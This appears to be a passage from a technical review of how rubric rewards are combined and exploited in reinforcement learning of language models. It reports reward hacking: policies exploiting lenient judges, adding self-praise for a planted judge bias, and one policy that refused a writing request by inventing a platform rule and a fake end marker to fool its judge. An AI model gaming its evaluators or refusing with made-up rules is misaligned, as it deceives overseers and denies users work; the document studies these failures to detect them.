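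The table shows how much each criterion is worth relative to the one for stating the running time. The last column gives the share of the total's variance that the method criterion would have if the marks were uncorrelated.

| Rule | Method | Running time | Empty input | Method's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 55% |
| DIVA | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 7% |
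| POW3R (λ = 0.5) | 1.58 | 1 | 0.79 | 46% |
| *CompoWorld* (λ = 0.25) | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 5% |
| Focal Reward | 0.13 | 1 | 3.06 | under 1% |
| *SAW* | 0.38 | 1 | 2.65 | 2% |

These figures leave out small stabilising constants, use the plain pass rate for P, and apply POW3R's full adjustment at once. They also apply *SAW* to single criteria in one group, although it was designed for whole scores over a whole batch.

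The one rollout that gets the method wrong could state the running time but not cover empty input, while another gets the method right but omits both. The correct explanation then scores higher with fixed points, by 2 to 1, and under POW3R, by 1.58 to 1. Under the other four rules, the wrong explanation scores higher.

DIVA's reweighting is stronger than its formula suggests, because criteria with more variable scores already have more influence when the weights are fixed. A criterion that half the rollouts meet affects the totals more than one that nearly all of them meet, and DIVA multiplies by that variance again. GDPO does the reverse by dividing each score by its standard deviation. Cook and colleagues aim to keep trivial or redundant checklist items from diluting the reward, and report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter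 model.

Tyagi and colleagues report that they beat GRPO with ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Yazdani and colleagues ran their own comparison on four rubric datasets, measuring the average share of available human points that the trained policies earned. It was 73.8% for GRPO with fixed points, 74.7% for POW3R and 73.1% for DIVA, which ignores human points. In *RuACT*, a third team's paper, a reweighting baseline modelled on POW3R gained 0.8 points over GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 0.2 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. These gains are interesting but too small to justify much added complexity.

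### Emphasising what the policy still misses

*CompoWorld* trains agents on tasks that span several services, such as looking up overdue tickets in a database and emailing the customers. Programs check each criterion, and the user's goal requires all of them. An agent that updates the record but never sends the message has failed, even if it met nine out of ten criteria. Giving more weight to the missing step makes sense here because none of the criteria are optional.

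The model trained in *CompoWorld* improved by 9.17 points on average across eight benchmarks, but that figure also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and the new training tasks. The formula gives its largest weight, λ + 1, to a criterion that every rollout fails. *CompoWorld* acknowledges that reweighting can't distinguish between rollouts on such a criterion, so the weight has no effect there.

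With Focal Reward, Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to open-ended answers, where not all criteria are essential. Their judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores each criterion from 0 to 10. They estimate P from those scores, recompute the weights while keeping their total the same, and rescore the pairs without calling the judge again. They report that the version starting from weights predicted by GPT-4o beat the strongest fixed-weight method in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. The version starting from equal weights lost one comparison, scoring 59.8 on Arena-Hard against 60.2 for the best fixed weights.

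*SAW* ("stage-aware" weighting) recomputes the reward weights from each batch instead of following a schedule of stages, so the weights reflect the stage of training only indirectly. In the tool-calling run where correctness levelled off early, it shifted weight to format, which was still changing. Adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

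Dividing by the mean makes *SAW*'s weights independent of a score's units but very sensitive to rare successes. If half the batch passes a pass-or-fail check, the coefficient for that score is 1. If one rollout in 500 passes, it is about 22, and if none does, it is 0. A single lucky answer or judge error could then dominate the weights for that batch.

### Inferring one quality from all the marks

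Yazdani and colleagues drop the weighted sum. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of exams, where a right answer to a hard question reveals something different from a right answer to an easy one. RRT assumes that each rollout has a single underlying quality z and treats the judge's verdicts as evidence about it. The probability that the rollout meets a criterion is

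P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *difficulty* b is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination* a determines how sharply that chance rises around b. RRT also assumes that quality follows a bell curve centred on 0, finds the most probable z given all the verdicts, and passes it to GRPO as the reward.

Under RRT, two answers to the date-range request that each miss one criterion can get different rewards. One rule that Yazdani and colleagues tested sets b = 1 − 2p and a = 1, which gives difficulties of −0.75 for the method, 0 for the running time, −1 for the example and 0.75 for empty input. With this rule, an answer that misses only empty input gets a reward of 0.39, and one that misses only the method gets 0.31. With one point per criterion, both would score 3 out of 4. RRT gives the second answer a lower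 reward because a good answer would be unlikely to miss such an easy criterion.

The main version trains a small network to predict a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and updates it with new verdicts as the policy changes. The network seems to matter, since the versions that set difficulty from pass rates instead did only about as well as ordinary GRPO.

The theory also gives an argument against fixed points. To detect small differences between answers near quality z, the best weights are proportional to

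aφ(u) / [P(1 − P)], where u = a(z − b)

and φ is the normal density. Suppose that two criteria have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1 and +1. Among answers of quality +1, the easy criterion should count about 1.5 times as much as the hard one. Among answers of quality −1, the hard one should count 1.5 times as much as the easy one. Yazdani and colleagues prove that once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is optimal at every quality level. The theorem concerns how well the total measures z, so it doesn't show that fixed points misstate what the user values.

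With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, RRT raised the average share of criteria met on the four datasets from 73.4% under GRPO to 75.1%. On the medical and science sets, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on criteria that the untrained policy often missed. But each condition had only one training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. With the other two policies, RRT was 0.2 points below GRPO and 0.1 above it, so the 1.7-point average gain with Qwen3.5-4B could be partly due to chance.

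RRT's stronger practical advantage is efficiency. The same parameters can be used to identify which unjudged criteria would reveal most about the current rollouts. Judging only the most informative half of the criteria cut judge requests on the medical and science sets by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%, while the average score stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. Models trained with RRT also gave shorter answers than those trained with GRPO in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

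Assuming a single quality works well for a rubric when better answers tend to do better on every criterion. The fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, so the assumption was a reasonable approximation on these datasets. It works poorly when criteria conflict. If one criterion rewards brevity and another rewards complete coverage, meeting the first may be evidence against meeting the second. Adding the test result to such a model raises a similar problem, because a response like Rollout B can explain its code perfectly even though the code is broken.

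### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) question whether a reward needs to include every criterion at once. They sort the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each stage of training, such as an epoch, the reward is the weighted score on a single class. The next stage uses another class, so no one has to decide how much accuracy should count relative to completeness.

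Lan and colleagues argue that summing the class scores weakens the learning signal because averaging reduces variance. If the class scores have equal variance and are not perfectly correlated, their weighted average varies less than any one of them. In groups of 16 answers to HealthBench prompts, the average variance was 0.10 for the full rubric score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes. Their conclusion doesn't follow directly for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation, as they also do, restores the spread that averaging removed. Averaging can also cancel independent judging errors.

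*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a better reason to separate criteria. When a judge compares two stories on a whole rubric, differences in style, coherence and other criteria can obscure a real difference in originality. By the paper's measure, this dilution is of order 1/K² for K equally weighted criteria, or about 1/100 for ten. Judging originality alone removes the interference from the other criteria.

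Lan and colleagues' results are more persuasive than their variance argument. They trained four Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, tested them on the other 1,000 and averaged five random seeds:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

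Both methods made the same number of updates. The order of the classes affected the result, so Lan and colleagues added a search that chooses the next class by testing the policy's performance. The developer no longer has to choose weights for the classes, but has to choose either their order or a score for the search to maximise. Choosing that score again raises the question of how to weight the classes.

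### Criteria that no rollout meets

When no rollout meets a criterion, writing the criterion into the prompt can work far better than sampling more answers. *RuACT* found that 64 further answers from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model met only 21% of such criteria. On 100 prompt–criterion pairs, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%, compared with 3% for generic instructions. The model could usually do what the criterion required but almost never did so unless asked.

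RuACT adds as many as three unmet criteria to the prompt, choosing those with the largest weights, and uses a frozen copy of the policy to generate an answer. If that answer earns a higher total reward than every ordinary rollout, RuACT takes the best ordinary rollout and computes the frozen copy's next-token probabilities at each point, given the expanded prompt. It then trains the policy to match those probabilities without the criteria in its prompt. Requiring a higher total reward is meant to avoid improving on one criterion at the expense of the others.

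When every rollout meets a criterion, RuACT has a language model propose narrower "child" criteria and keeps up to three that separate the current answers. The parent keeps half its weight, and the children share the other half. *RARE* replaces criteria instead, which can also restore score differences between rollouts but changes what the rubric measures.

The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 59.1% on four medical and science benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 57.3% for the reweighting baseline. After training, it met 43% of the criteria that no rollout had met at the start, while GRPO met 35%. So ordinary training is enough to meet many of these criteria, probably because improvements on other criteria carry over. The child criteria raised agreement between the reward and an independent AI judge from 57.7% to 60.8%, a small improvement for the extra judging they require.

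### When a rare failure matters most

A criterion that the policy learns from quickly isn't necessarily one that matters to the user. Suppose that 1% of a medical model's answers recommend a dangerous dose. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no such answer, and nearly all the rest contain exactly one. The safety criterion has a pass rate of 7/8 in almost every group where the policy could learn from the failure. A rule that gives less weight to criteria with high pass rates reduces the safety criterion's weight in those groups, even if a physician gave it 10 points.

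| Method | Protection for important criteria |
|---|---|
| DIVA | None from human points; a small constant keeps every weight above zero |
| POW3R | Human points, a bounded multiplier and equal weight for each category |
| *CompoWorld* | A minimum weight of λ |
| Focal Reward | Human or model-set base weights, with almost no lower limit |
| *SAW* | Optional priority weights that multiply its own |
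| RRT | None; human points do not enter the reward |
| Alternating classes | Fixed points within a class; other classes count for nothing during that stage |
| *RuACT* | Original weights, and priority for the heaviest unmet criteria |

POW3R has the clearest safeguard because its multiplier is bounded. If the multiplier could range from 0.5 to 2, the exchange rate between two criteria in the same category could change by a factor of four at most. In Focal Reward, the exchange rate between the method and empty-input criteria in the date-range example changed by a factor of 49. Priority weights in *SAW* offer limited help. Doubling the method's priority in the same example raises its value from 0.38 to 0.76, which is still less than the value of stating the running time.

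RRT penalises a good answer for failing an easy criterion, which may catch some rare failures. But it treats a dangerous dose only as evidence about general quality, so enough good marks elsewhere can outweigh it. In alternating training, a longer answer with a wrong dose can get a higher reward during the completeness stage than a shorter, safe one, and a later accuracy stage has to correct this.

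*MetaRubric* (2026) addresses the objection. It sorts criteria into four severity classes (nice to have, should have, must have and contraindication), with a higher base weight for each successive class. It then shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy keeps failing, under constraints meant to preserve the rubric's priorities. A grading pass independent of the training reward measures the failures, so the weights don't depend on the marks that the policy is learning to maximise.

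The harm would barely show in average scores if these protections failed. If dangerous doses rose from 1% to 3% of answers and each rubric had 20 criteria, the share of criteria met would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, less than most of the gains reported for reweighting. For rare but grave failures, it is safer to leave the criterion out of the reweighting and apply a veto after the group comparison, as Song and colleagues did. The penalty then stays the same however rarely the policy fails.

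## How models exploit judging errors and gaps in the rubric

Gates, vetoes and adaptive weights all use the judge's marks, which can mislead in two ways. The first is a judging error. Suppose an answer to the date-range request says that the function "handles edge cases", and the judge credits it with describing what happens with empty input, which the answer never mentions. A better judge would fix this. The second is a gap in the rubric. Suppose another answer meets every criterion but also recommends a Python function that doesn't exist. It gets full marks even if the judge marks every criterion correctly, because no criterion covers invented functions.

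Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure judging errors and gaps in the rubric separately. To find the errors, they compared the training judge's marks with those of stronger judges using the same rubric. To find the gaps, they had the stronger judges compare answers with and without the rubric.

### A weak judge and a strong one

They first measured how often candidate judges make mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they later trained, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each candidate judge marked the answers against rubrics from RubricHub. They compared these marks with the majority vote of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A false positive is a criterion that the candidate judge credits and the panel does not, and a false negative is the reverse.

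| Candidate judge | False positives, medicine | False negatives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are percentages of all marks, so a judge's chance of crediting an unmet criterion is higher than the figure in the table. If answers failed 70% of the science criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly credited 28% of those failures. The weaker judges' errors are also mostly too generous, which a policy can exploit.

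The researchers then trained the policy with GRPO in four runs, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one in each subject. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They define the *exploitation rate* as

(weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

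Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the date-range request for its account of the method (2 points), its running time (1 point) and its treatment of empty input (1 point). If all three panel models reject only the account of the method, the rate is 2/4, or 50%. The measure is deliberately conservative, so if even one panel model accepts that account, the rate is 0.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

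The rate can rise even if a policy finds no new ways to exploit the judge. Once the policy runs out of genuine improvements, the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the few new credits. Better evidence of exploitation is that the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, followed the panel's. In the weak-judge run, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

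The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts' marks on a separate set of answers, using an agreement score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct. Each configuration also had only one training run.

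### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had one language model describe why each of 53,447 credits was wrongly given and another sort the descriptions into categories. The examples here apply those categories to the date-range request.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the running time and the reason for it. The answer gives only the running time. |
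| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a description of what happens with empty input. The code handles this case, but the explanation never mentions it. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires sorting by start date. The answer says that the function "organises the ranges first". |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have learned to trigger more of the mistakes that judges already make.

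Although the judges' instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of its parts, the most common specific error was overlooking one of several required conditions, at 33% of all cases. A rubric writer can make this error less likely by splitting compound criteria. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the instructions for the rubric-writing model require this and suggest that most criteria containing the word "and" can be split.

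### What a false credit is worth

When the judge wrongly credits a rollout with meeting a criterion, the rollout earns that criterion's full weight. Suppose four rollouts pass their tests and get the same holistic rating, so their rewards can differ only through their rubric scores. Rollout E mentions using "the standard merging method" without explaining it, and the judge wrongly gives it the 2 points for a correct account of the method.

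| Rollout | What the explanation covers | Correct score | Advantage with correct marks | Judge's score | Advantage with the false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Names a method without explaining it | 0 | −0.90 | 0.4 | +0.90 |
| F | Running time | 0.2 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.30 |
| G | Running time and empty input | 0.4 | +1.51 | 0.4 | +0.90 |
| H | Nothing in the rubric | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −1.51 |

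Because of one wrong mark, the update reinforces E's empty phrase as strongly as G's two correct statements. The error also makes F's advantage negative, although the judge marked F correctly. If the account of the method had been worth only 1 point, E's advantage would have been 0.

Faking a criterion adds w × f / W to the reward on average, where w is the criterion's weight, W is the rubric's total weight and f is the chance that the judge credits the imitation. A 10-point criterion that the judge wrongly credits 30% of the time adds an average of 3 points per attempt before division by W, while a 2-point criterion that it wrongly credits 90% of the time adds 1.8. Rubric writers give important criteria large weights, which also makes those criteria the most rewarding to fake.

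Changing a criterion's weight doesn't change whether the policy gains more by faking that criterion than by meeting it. If the policy explains the method correctly in 30% of attempts and a stock phrase fools the judge in 60%, the phrase earns twice as much reward on average at any weight. Lowering the weight reduces the gain from targeting the criterion, but the phrase still earns more than the explanation. It is safer to use the most reliable check available, such as a program or a stronger judge, for the criteria with the largest weights.

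### Adding a known bias to the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against its rubric. A second checks only for a chosen feature, and answers with that feature get a bonus of 0.5. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts collecting the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

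They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The bonus rewarded one of four features, which were certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise in the answer, or a fixed layout. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The table gives the step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

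| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. It is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On each dataset, the higher a feature's ratio, the sooner the policy found it. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good answers tend to contain the feature, rewarding good answers also spreads it. Six runs are too few to establish this, and how often the policy produces a feature at the start may matter too. Wang and colleagues suspect that two combinations, a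 warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking because the feature was rare.

Once the policy had found a feature, the feature usually spread quickly through its answers. The fixed layout spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Qwen3-4B also had trouble producing this layout on request, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias is therefore most dangerous when it rewards something the policy can already do easily.

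Training on HealthBench with a bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Such damage might not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to chat prompts, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bonus.

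### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' work, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 ratings. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning to write out their own first. The researchers then used each judge's ratings as the reward for training policies with GRPO.

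Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got the top rating of 9 from their training judge, but their ratings from the reference judge eventually fell. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall. Giving the largest one rubrics written by the reference judge didn't prevent it either.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges also got high ratings from the reference judge, but one of them, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, did so by tricking it. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal as correct and invented a rule that banned this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.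 Even after they changed the judge's instructions to target the trick, the reference judge still rated such answers highly.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% there, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. The policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower.

When the researchers trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the reference judge's reasoning, policies fooled the training judge but no longer fooled the reference judge. Judges that had imitated this reasoning had probably also picked up the reference judge's weaknesses, so the same trick worked on both. High marks from a second judge are therefore weak evidence if the two judges can make the same mistake. Using models from three companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, reduces this risk but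 doesn't eliminate it.

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers was also a poor guide to how a judge would perform in training. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge only 85.9. Yet the reference judge's scores fell for policies trained with the first, and a policy trained with the second learned to fool the reference judge. A fixed test set doesn't contain the unusual answers that a policy discovers as training raises its reward.

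A verifier limits the damage only if the combining rule stops high judge scores from making up for failed tests. Suppose such a refusal fooled the judge completely on the date-range request. It would fail the tests but could get 1.0 for the rubric and 1.0 for the rescaled rating. With equal weights, its total of 2.00 would beat the 1.96 for A's working code. A gate on the tests would reduce the refusal's reward to 0.

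### When the marks are right and the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues' second comparison concerns what the rubric leaves out. They took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

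| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the total weight in 500 rubrics, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

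Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors may come simply from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. Even without the rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges with no rubric also preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons. In science, however, one preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. A judge's overall preference therefore doesn't reliably measure true quality in every subject.

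Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical policies' answers on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. This balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the policies had trained on the RubricHub rubrics and the judges who gave the overall ratings saw no rubric. Testing whether more balanced rubrics reduce the drop would require training on them.

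### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also be incomplete in the sense that its criteria separate bad answers from good ones but give the same score to good and excellent ones. Zhang and colleagues show why this matters more as training continues. They start from the policy that best balances reward r against the penalty for leaving the original model. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

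exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, raising an answer's reward from 0.5 to 1 makes it about 148 times as probable relative to other answers. The best-scoring answers soon dominate, so the policy depends heavily on whether the reward ranks those answers correctly.

Their theorem gives the effect of a wrong ranking when the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a correct ranking, the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the original model 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers barely changes this rate, but reversing the order of the better half lowers it to about 60%. GRPO doesn't find this ideal policy exactly, but the argument explains how a crude rubric can help at first and mislead later.

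Their remedy is to write finer criteria by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, then compares two answers from stronger models and adds or refines criteria that distinguish them. It then repeats the comparison with the two answers that score highest under the revised rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.

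Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics. The win rates compare each trained model with Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of answers from a stronger or weaker model, counting ties as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
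|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining rubrics with better answers improved agreement mainly on strong answers, and policies trained on the refined rubrics did better. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics didn't decline until much later. The results don't fully match the theory, since the rubrics that produced the best policies had slightly lower agreement on strong answers than the rubrics in the row above. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, but the policies'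 HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Is the rubric or the sum to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline that remains with a strong judge to what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, because grouping the same medical criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

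Its researchers also tested the rewards before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

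A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed each reward by about 1 point, so differences of that size mean little. The first edit supports the case against the sum, because merely naming an item no longer raises the reward once the criteria are grouped. The second edit supports Mahmoud and colleagues, because no criterion forbids needless tests and the large penalty appears only with ProRubric, which adds text about what makes an answer fail. Deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward under either the sum or the grouped criteria, so grouping alone doesn't make the reward depend much on the most important decision.

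Training results don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues delayed the decline in their own runs by improving the criteria while keeping the weighted average throughout, although they say a weighted average is not the best way to combine criteria. Even ProRubric, which changes both how criteria are worded and how they are combined, left medical answers less appropriate than the untrained model's.

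The two explanations overlap, because a fault that the rubric omits is in effect a criterion with a weight of zero. Adding the fault to a weighted sum lowers the reward for answers that contain it, but the policy can still offset the loss with points earned on other criteria. Grouping criteria prevents this within a group, but only for faults that the rubric names. Grouping also combines several criteria into one requirement, and judges often credit such requirements when an answer meets only part of them.

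*Rubric Dropout* (2026) objects that negative criteria take extra work to write, and instead randomly leaves criteria out of the reward during training. This may reduce reward hacking, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

An experiment that varies the criteria and the combining rule independently could separate the explanations. Researchers would train the same policy with the same judge on four rewards:

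| Reward | Expected result if omissions are the main cause | Expected result if the sum is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, summed | Quality falls | Quality falls |
| Original criteria, grouped | Quality falls | Quality holds |
| Added criteria for errors and padding, summed | Quality holds | Quality falls |
| Added criteria for errors and padding, grouped | Quality holds | Quality holds |

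If quality held only in the last case, both changes would be necessary. Experts who hadn't seen the rubrics should rate the answers, since AI judges without a rubric can disagree as sharply as they did in science. The researchers could also use tasks where programs can check every criterion, and leave some of the criteria out of the reward. They would then know exactly what the rubric omitted, and judging errors could not affect the result.

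## Testing a combined reward before and during training

A team can find many of these faults before training. Whoever approves the reward needs the judge, a few hundred answers from the untrained policy, and the complete formula, including its weights and gates. The team can run two checks at that stage and the others during training, when the policy begins to write answers that nobody thought to test.

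### Edit answers and see how the reward changes

The simplest check is to edit real answers in one known way at a time and score both versions. The reward should fall when an edit makes an answer worse, and barely change when the quality stays the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this test on 300 clinical answers, and the researchers also applied it to a single rating for the whole rubric. Changes in reward are given in points, where one point is a hundredth of the maximum reward.

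| Edit | What a sound reward would do | Weighted sum | One rating for the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | Barely move | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | Barely move | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | Fall | +0.3 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | Fall sharply | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | Stay the same | +1.1 | +1.0 |

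When the scores were summed, deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did. If the effects are additive, deleting the key advice and adding one name would raise an answer's reward by about 6 points.

The approver should also test edits in pairs, because in a sum, a gain in one component can offset a loss in another. In the date-range example, suppose rollout A's explanation covers only the method. If you break A's code and also complete the explanation, you get rollout B, and the total falls only from 1.96 to 1.89. Testing the broken code alone would not reveal this, because that edit lowers the total by a full point.

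The test reveals what a policy could gain by, but it is less good at predicting the outcome of training. The researchers repeated it in three other subjects and added an edit that inserts correct, relevant material that no criterion requires:

| Subject | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Appropriateness after training on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
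| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

An approver who tested only naming would have passed the science reward, which made answers less appropriate. But rejecting every reward that gave credit for unrequested material would have ruled out the writing reward, even though it made answers better.

Editing answers is also a quick way to test a fix, such as the added criterion that the answer stay in scope and suit the user. The judge marked this criterion unmet for 54% of the original answers, 82% after the researchers inserted rubric terms, and 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The criterion discourages padding but does little to penalize omitting the key advice.

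Testing 300 answers and six edited versions of each takes 2,100 gradings. A training run in that paper used 153,600, so the test adds about 1.4% more grading. Writing the edits and checking that each one changes only what it should takes more work than the grading.

### Screen the judge for known loopholes

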